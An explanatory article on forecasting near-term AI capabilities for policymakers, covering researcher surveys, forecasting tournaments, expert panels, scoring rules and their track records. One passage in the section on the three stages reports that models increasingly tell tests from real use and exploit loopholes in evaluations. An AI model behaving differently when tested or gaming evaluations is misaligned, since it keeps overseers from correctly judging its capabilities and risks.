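# Forecasting near-term AI capabilities for policy: the methods, their record, and why the dates differ

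## What analysts are trying to forecast, and why it is hard

AI capability forecasting estimates what future artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. A capability here is something testers can show a system doing under stated conditions, such as finishing a week-long software task unaided, whether or not anyone uses the system for that. Some forecasts cover decades, but policy analysts mostly need near-term ones, covering a few months to about three years. They mostly watch frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

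Governments work slowly, which is why they want such forecasts. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through. Developers work faster. In late 2025, four companies released major new models within 25 days, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

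Legal scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses it alongside an older difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. A government can steer a technology early on, before its effects are known, but by the time they are clear, people and firms have adapted to the technology and changing course is hard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the AI version an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable.

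People disagree about whether it is worse to regulate AI too much or too little. Most states fear overregulation more than underregulation, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Closing Window for AI Governance* warns that even the AI Act may be premature and could tie institutions to a path that AI doesn't follow. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a European study of expert opinion, most respondents expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent objected that lagging behind is not a failure, because regulation sets out values that new technologies then have to fit. That seems right for many rules. Legislators can ban fraud, for example, without forecasting how fraudsters will write their emails. Forecasts matter for measures that take a long time to prepare and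 have to be ready when a particular capability arrives.

### Three stages

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. In the first, some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, deployment, firms put the capability into products and working routines. In the third, effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at scale. A model that finishes the week-long software task in a laboratory has reached the first stage. A coding agent that does the same for paying customers belongs to the second, and a fall in programmer hiring that statisticians can trace to such agents belongs to the third.

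The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector only two to four decades after electrification began. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, citing ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. But that figure measures how quickly people tried a free website, which belongs to the second stage, and it is little evidence of how soon the third will follow. The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a better reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*: the companies that do or finance frontier research also own much of the software that every sector depends on, so a new model can reach billions of people through an ordinary update.

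Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The stage a government should watch depends on the policy. Governments have to base security measures on the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely released, but they can base labour and education policy on the third, which gives them more time to observe.

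The first stage is also the hardest to see from outside. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. Some frameworks therefore measure an input, typically compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Outsiders can check compute more easily, but it is a crude stand-in for capability because equal compute doesn't guarantee equal capability. Developers can also arrange to stay just under a compute threshold.

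### What the big terms mean

The most quoted forecasts concern very ambitious targets, and the same label can refer to different ones. In the surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much easier target. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely, whether or not employers have actually made the switch.

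Even a report that discusses these definitions can confuse them. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their text, then checked and revised it. Their summary uses the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, but their chapter on definitions uses Müller and Bostrom's and attaches that wording to an AI Impacts result. They also describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, which the survey question doesn't.

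Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is an even looser term. OpenAI's charter ties it to "most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on their scale GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scored 57%. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A date for AGI is nearly meaningless without a definition. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they had in mind and the lead time they thought they had.

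### Writing a question that someone can check

Nobody can score an answer to "will AI do science?" An optimist could claim it has happened already and a sceptic could deny it for ever. A forecaster needs something more like this invented example:

> By 31 December 2027, will an AI system reach the main finding of at least 20 out of 40 unpublished biology studies? The system will be given only each study's research question and raw data, with no human help after the first instruction. Three biologists named in advance will judge whether it reached the findings.

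The question specifies a task, a success rate, the conditions, a date and a judge. If any of these is left out, the same argument starts again. The success rate can change the answer by a factor of five or more. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best models completed software tasks of about two and a half hours half the time, but at a required success rate of 80% the length fell to 20 or 30 minutes. Both figures are now out of date and are given here only to show the gap. The conditions also affect the answer. Using unpublished studies ensures that the system hasn't read the answers during training, and banning help ensures that a human doesn't do the difficult parts.

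Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, adopt the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's four requirements for a good target. It should be well defined, possible to judge objectively and unambiguously, reasonably likely in the near term, and informative to decision-makers. They admit that such targets are very hard to write. The biology question, for example, can be judged, but it leaves out much of what "doing science" meant, including choosing which question is worth asking. Narrowing a target also tends to make it easier to reach, so precise questions may produce earlier dates than broad ones for that reason alone.

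One remedy is to break the large target into several smaller ones and forecast each. Analysts can also avoid reading too much into a single result. Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, are very precise, but *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cautions that an excellent score does not prove that a public institution could rely on the system.

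### Distributions, medians and calibration

A useful forecast rarely consists of one year. Suppose a forecaster gives the biology result a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 80% by 2045, with the remaining 20% spread over later years and never. Together those numbers describe a probability distribution. Its median is 2031, the year by which she thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. She isn't predicting 2031. She might give that particular year a chance of only 7%, and an official who reads the median as an appointment has thrown away the one-in-four chance that the thing arrives by the end of 2028. (Survey reports add a second kind of median, the answer of the middle respondent, and it is easy to confuse the two.)

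Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance occur. A single outcome can't show whether she is well calibrated, since even events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Checking calibration therefore takes many forecasts whose dates have passed, and for the largest AI targets there are none. Sarma and colleagues list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good calibration on questions about next year is some evidence of skill, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on an event with no precedent.

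### A short history of a young field

Technological forecasting can work. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as an exception. Chess had a rating scale that everyone accepted and three decades of data, while HLMI has neither.

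Uncertainty in the inputs also compounds. Bengio and colleagues estimate that language-model algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, but the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, developers could reach the same performance with 8 times less compute at the low rate and 216 times less at the high rate. That difference matters greatly to a regulator whose rules depend on how many actors can afford a given capability.

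Miles Brundage argued in *Modeling progress in AI* (2015) that claims about the pace and causes of AI progress were rarely specific enough for anyone to test their assumptions. He broadened the complaint in his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compared AI with energy policy. Energy analysts have detailed data on prices and volumes from the US Energy Information Administration, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change openly collects and compares expert views. They still disagree, and climate change remains unsolved, but they argue over explicit models and scenarios. AI analysts had nothing similar and often built their views of the future from scratch.

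Brundage gives persuasive examples of the consequences. In 2005, the main American AI association marked its 25th anniversary with a collection of essays about the next 25 years. The contributors mentioned neural networks only once, in passing, yet within about seven years neural networks had begun to transform the field. The developers of the techniques behind deepfakes, artificial videos that show a chosen person's face, also failed to foresee that use, though a little deliberate thought might have been enough. Brundage asked people to recognise such developments as plausible and hedge against them, without expecting anyone to predict them in detail.

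Brundage proposed bringing unstated assumptions into the open, where others could challenge them, and tried to do so through structured elicitation of expert views, scenario planning and formal modelling. His 2017 elicitations and scenario workshop revealed disagreements that participants hadn't noticed, but the samples were small and the workshop ran short of time. His simulation of openness in AI research was never fully developed. A simpler game-theory exercise, on whether an "AI arms race" really has the structure people assume, was more useful. Brundage acknowledges that much of his evidence is anecdotal. None of these exercises tested whether participants' forecasts improved, so in 2019 the case for the methods rested mainly on reasoning rather than on evidence that they worked.

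The gap he described has since narrowed. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, has published a *Preliminary Report*. But Sarma and colleagues still judge the forecasting infrastructure immature.

In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to establish what AI forecasting researchers should work on. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then respond again. Of 32 people they invited, 15 took part and 12 went on to rate research questions and methods from 1 to 5. The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers (4.54). Among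 methods, they preferred combinations of statistics and human judgement (4.52) to prediction markets (3.18) and forecasting tournaments (2.99). Only six to eight people scored each of these items, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that practitioners were overrepresented, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Still, the top two questions reflect real problems, since forecasters couldn't yet show that their long-range forecasts were any good and weren't sure how officials should use them.

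### One date or a range

Sarma and colleagues answer the second worry by proposing that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Bengio and colleagues think that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Lazar similarly proposes starting from plausible extensions of present systems and asking how each would affect present-day society, without first settling which will happen.

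Forecasters who disagree sharply about AI can still support the same decision. Suppose a testing laboratory takes two years to build and costs 1 unit, and not having it when a dangerous capability arrives would cause a loss of 20 units. If the laboratory would prevent that loss, starting now is worthwhile whenever the chance of arrival within those two years is above 5%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 10% and 40% should therefore both support building it. If the potential loss were 4 units, the threshold would rise to 25% and their forecasts would lead to different decisions, so somebody would have to work out which of them has the better reasons.

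So planning for a range of futures reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it, because no agency has the budget to prepare for everything that someone finds plausible. An agency that doesn't judge likelihood at all will probably prepare for whichever future it has heard described most vividly. Brundage saw this risk in scenario work, where people who read only a few scenarios can become overconfident in them.

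## Surveys of AI researchers

The most direct way to forecast AI is to ask the people who build it. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, including the 100 most-cited AI authors and the participants in two conferences, one on the theory of AI and one on AGI. Of those invited, 170 answered. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition, a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably take the prospect more seriously than most of their colleagues, so the survey is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

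AI Impacts has since run the main series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people from six venues, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the survey tried to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts and worriers. The invitation gave the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

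### From answers to a curve

AI Impacts puts every question about timing in two forms and gives each respondent only one of them throughout. In the give-a-year form, she states how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the give-a-probability form, she states the chance that it will have happened within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a slip in an early survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency.)

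Either way, each respondent supplies three points. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to them, a flexible curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and one for its scale. They then average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ assigns to the event happening within $t$ years, the pooled forecast is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

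The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can differ from the typical respondent's own 50% year. In an invented example, two researchers both use the simplest gamma curve, with a constant chance of arrival each year. One gives the event a 50% chance of happening within 10 years and the other within 100. After 26 years their curves stand at 83.5% and 16.5%, so the pooled median is 26 years, whereas averaging their two medians would give 55. Neither method is wrong, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the pooling depend on such judgement calls. A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it can only represent a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come by having a very long tail.

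These are the results for the two broadest targets. The dates are the years by which the pooled probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

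AI Impacts released the fourth survey only in September 2026. Its figures here come from a press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. AI Impacts excluded almost a quarter of the replies from the analysis because it had invited those respondents by mistake.

In the 2023 survey, the pooled chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The chance of full automation did not reach 10% until 2037.

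### Two targets, 69 years apart

The last column of the table is very hard to explain. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, even though neither target depends on adoption and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to take over every occupation, or be very close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that would explain the gap only if respondents expected decades of disruption, which seems unlikely. The questions leading up to the full-automation question seem a more likely cause. Respondents first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated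 and dated that too. Someone who has just pictured a particular job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. This is a guess, and testing it would require asking both groups the same preliminary questions.

Whatever the cause of the gap, most respondents can't have based their answers on a worked-out view of how AI will develop, because such a view would have kept the two dates close together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the conflict. Averaging the dates wouldn't resolve it. An analyst who quotes the survey should give both dates, since quoting only one amounts to choosing a conclusion.

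The form of the question has a smaller but still substantial effect. In 2023, respondents asked to give years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put them 34 years away. This 17-year gap is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues estimate for such framing effects. It also exceeds the widely noted 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That drop is still real, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of forms both times, and even the 34-year estimate was below the pooled figure for 2022. But comparing two surveys that used different forms could easily show a false trend or hide a real one.

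AI Impacts also estimated timelines a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it. For example, if a researcher has worked in a field for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This is some reason to think that the full-automation answers are the outliers, but it is weak evidence because the calculation assumes steady progress and "human level" in one's own area is a much narrower target.

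### Forecasts for particular tasks

AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks and received around 250 estimates for each. These estimates are much closer to what an analyst with a three-year horizon needs. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They gave at least even odds by 2028 to an AI system building a payment-processing website from scratch, and to one downloading and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) without human help.

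Some of the forecasts are now old enough to compare with events:

- **School essays.** The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by about 2026. Chatbots were doing it by 2023.
- **Laundry.** The same respondents expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years. In 2023 the new respondents still placed this in the future.
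- **Competition mathematics.** Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, was supposed to take more than 30 years from 2016. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so this isn't quite the same as sitting the exam.
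- **Security flaws.** In 2023 AI Impacts added the task of finding and patching a flaw in a widely used open-source project, and respondents expected it within about a decade. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a contest in which the entrants' automated systems found 18 real, previously unknown flaws in open-source software and wrote patches for 11.
- **Fine-tuning.** In PostTrainBench, a test that researchers released in December 2025, AI agents had ten hours to improve small open models, and the better agents raised their scores unaided. That is close to the task to which respondents had given even odds by 2028.

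In this small selection, respondents predicted dates that were too late for language, mathematics and code and too early for robots. It would be rash to compute an accuracy score from these results. Each date marks a 50% chance, so about half the events should arrive early even if the forecasts are perfect, and one advance in language models can bring several tasks forward at once. The definition of feasibility also makes the forecasts hard to check. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system for it within a year. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task may also be feasible without one, because laboratories may not have tried it.

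The give-a-probability form is also imprecise at short range, because its earliest checkpoint is ten years away. A researcher who expects something next year and another who expects it in five years might both answer "95% within ten years". The near-term date attributed to each of them then depends on the shape of the gamma curve. For anything in the next three years, the give-a-year answers deserve more attention.

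The task forecasts don't closely match the HLMI dates either. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks common to both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Part of the difference arises because a task expected in five years can't move 13 years earlier. But of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later, even though the HLMI date moved earlier over the same period. Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or settle a famous open problem in mathematics, an ordering that looks doubtful after the Putnam result.

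The accuracy of people's near-term forecasts may not yet show whose long-range dates to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

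The longer record of predictions about human-level AI is not encouraging. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions published since 1950. The predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions were much like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

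The study doesn't draw on a random sample of opinion, because people with nothing striking to say about when human-level AI will arrive mostly don't publish a date. Armstrong and Sotala also had to reduce each statement to a single year, although the forecasters meant different things by AI and often wrote imprecisely. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed in 2012, so the study is better evidence that the predictions were inconsistent than that they were wrong.

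The AI Impacts surveys avoid the first two problems, and their results don't fit the pattern of a date that stays 20 years ahead. Researchers put even odds of HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two figures fall inside the range Armstrong and Sotala considered suspicious, but researchers arrived there by changing their minds, and a future survey could show whether their estimates stay there.

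### What the surveys are good for

The low response rate may be less of a problem than many readers think. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) cites an analysis that would predict a rate of about 10% for a mailing to over 20,000 people, and a similar survey of AI researchers that got 4%. A low rate biases the results only if those who reply think differently from those who don't. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Respondents were less likely to work in industry or to be highly cited. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Correcting for that would make the pooled date slightly earlier. Citation counts and time in the field made no significant difference to the HLMI forecasts.

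The lookup can't correct for any shortage of respondents from frontier companies. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the fourth survey think employees of these companies are probably underrepresented, because the companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This matters a good deal for forecasts of capability, since these employees see new models months before anyone else. They also have money and reputations tied to rapid progress, so including more of them would add bias as well as information.

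Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that people with an ideological stake didn't flood the survey, and they are probably right. But it also means that the forecast comes largely from people who had not studied the question. Building AI systems is a different skill from estimating dates, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own subjects.

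The average of many forecasts can be accurate even when the individual forecasts aren't, because independent errors cancel out. The framing results show that many of the researchers' errors are shared, since changing the question shifts thousands of answers in the same direction. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what researchers think on average, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

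The respondents also give dates without arguments. In 2016 some were confident that HLMI would arrive within a decade, while others gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of the century. The pooled curve doesn't show what each group thought the other had overlooked, which a policy analyst would want to know.

AI Impacts makes a modest case for still using the numbers. A government deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. AI Impacts recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that justify more careful analysis, rather than acting on the exact values. This seems about right, since a survey can show that some serious researchers expect HLMI soon but can't settle whether a ministry should plan for 2035 or 2050.

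The series shows how opinion moves better than any single survey can. The questions have barely changed, and the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences answered much like those from the four new venues, so the 13-year drop doesn't come from asking a different group. If researchers had learned nothing since 2016, their dates should have drifted slightly later, because each year without HLMI is mild evidence against the earliest dates. Instead, the HLMI date came 19 years closer in eight years. A group that weighed the evidence well would sometimes move its dates earlier and sometimes later. All three revisions to the HLMI date were earlier, which hints that researchers have been adjusting too slowly, but one of the three was a single year, and the date for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2022.

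The series is also slow, and the fourth survey's answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them. Quicker polls exist but are small and use other definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. This is a lower bar than AI Impacts' standard of outperforming everyone at every task for less money, so the poll's figures can't be added to the AI Impacts series as a fifth point.

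AI Impacts promises its respondents anonymity. This probably makes their answers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from tracking named researchers across surveys to see whose forecasts are consistently accurate.

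## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and markets

Forecasting tournaments and standing panels record each person's forecasts, which an anonymous survey can't do. The organisers write questions that will resolve, meaning that somebody can look up the answer on a known date. Forecasters can often revise their numbers as news arrives, and when a question resolves the organisers score everyone who answered it. In prediction markets, traders bet money on similar questions. A contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents is roughly a 40% forecast.

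Many of these exercises include superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the early 2010s. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. They had this large advantage on geopolitical questions, but have done much worse on AI.

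### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens. The first scores $(0.05 - 1)^2 = 0.90$ and the second $(0.40 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. If it hadn't happened, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.16. The more confident forecast therefore scores a little better when it is right but much worse when it is wrong. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

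The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$, she expects to score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term, so she does best by making the first term zero, which means stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Brier scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions. If an organiser asks mainly about events that almost certainly won't happen, many forecasters will score well even if they have little skill.

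### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, and Ezra Karger and colleagues wrote up the results. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity. There were 169 participants, split roughly evenly between the two groups. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

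By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
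| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Those forecasts would earn very bad Brier scores on the Olympiad alone, about 0.95 and 0.84. But the four rows are not independent failures. Language models improved faster than people expected between 2022 and 2025, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four wrong.

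The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. General pessimism about new technology therefore can't explain their errors on AI.

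Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, but there was no sign that it beat the algorithm that extended the trend. An analyst should probably start from the trend and ask forecasters for reasons to depart from it.

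### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 because a tournament that ends in October can't show how people respond to next year's models. LEAP sends new questions to the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

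LEAP improves on the AI Impacts surveys. It recruits technical staff at frontier companies, whom a search of conference papers tends to miss. Its median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, while AI Impacts asked for about 15. Respondents see the rules for resolving each question before they answer, and their pay depends partly on a proper scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues add that following the same individuals may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

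Recruitment is a weak point. Of the 4,013 people on the four lists of experts, 280 completed at least one survey. That response rate, about 7%, is less than half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the observable characteristics of the people they had set out to sample, and the main conclusions didn't change. But reweighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as enjoying forecasting.

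Most questions ask for a range, but the answers to even precise questions depend on the background figures supplied with them. For the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the median expert gave a central forecast of 18% and a low forecast of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The survey had told respondents that the current share was 2%. A later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%, so the central forecast, intended as a ninefold rise, became a roughly fourfold one.

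The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. But a quarter of experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Even if a government could identify the best expert and rely on that person's forecasts alone, it would on average remove only about half of the variation.

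Most of this disagreement is between people in the same profession. Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average. This suggests that when these professions appear to disagree in public, they are often answering different questions.

#### AGI by 2050, with conditions

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

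The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also answered 80% and gave a median year of 2047.

People will quote this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", which drops the condition. If one person held all the median views, her overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. It would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This is approximate, because different people supplied the medians. The definition also excludes any system that a company keeps for its own use, however capable, so a security agency should expect the underlying capability somewhat earlier. HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys includes physical work and doesn't require commercial availability, so the HLMI and AGI dates aren't interchangeable.

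A vague question can be resolved by having the panel judge the outcome, but this has caused confusion. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that these are different quantities. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute has since corrected the wording, though some respondents probably misread the question.

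Members of the panel have started to change their minds. In both the first and eighth surveys, respondents rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were modest, even though AI had already overtaken the panel's forecasts on several questions during the nine months between the surveys.

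### How recent forecasts have turned out

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts what accuracy the best AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports.

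The median forecast was too low, but calling it wrong by four or five years overstates how much the programming ability of AI had changed, because the benchmark is small. One reader of the institute's post noted that the hard subset had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant solving five. When LEAP asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models had collectively. The benchmark's operators also replace the problems over time, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later models may score lower on a new set, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless.

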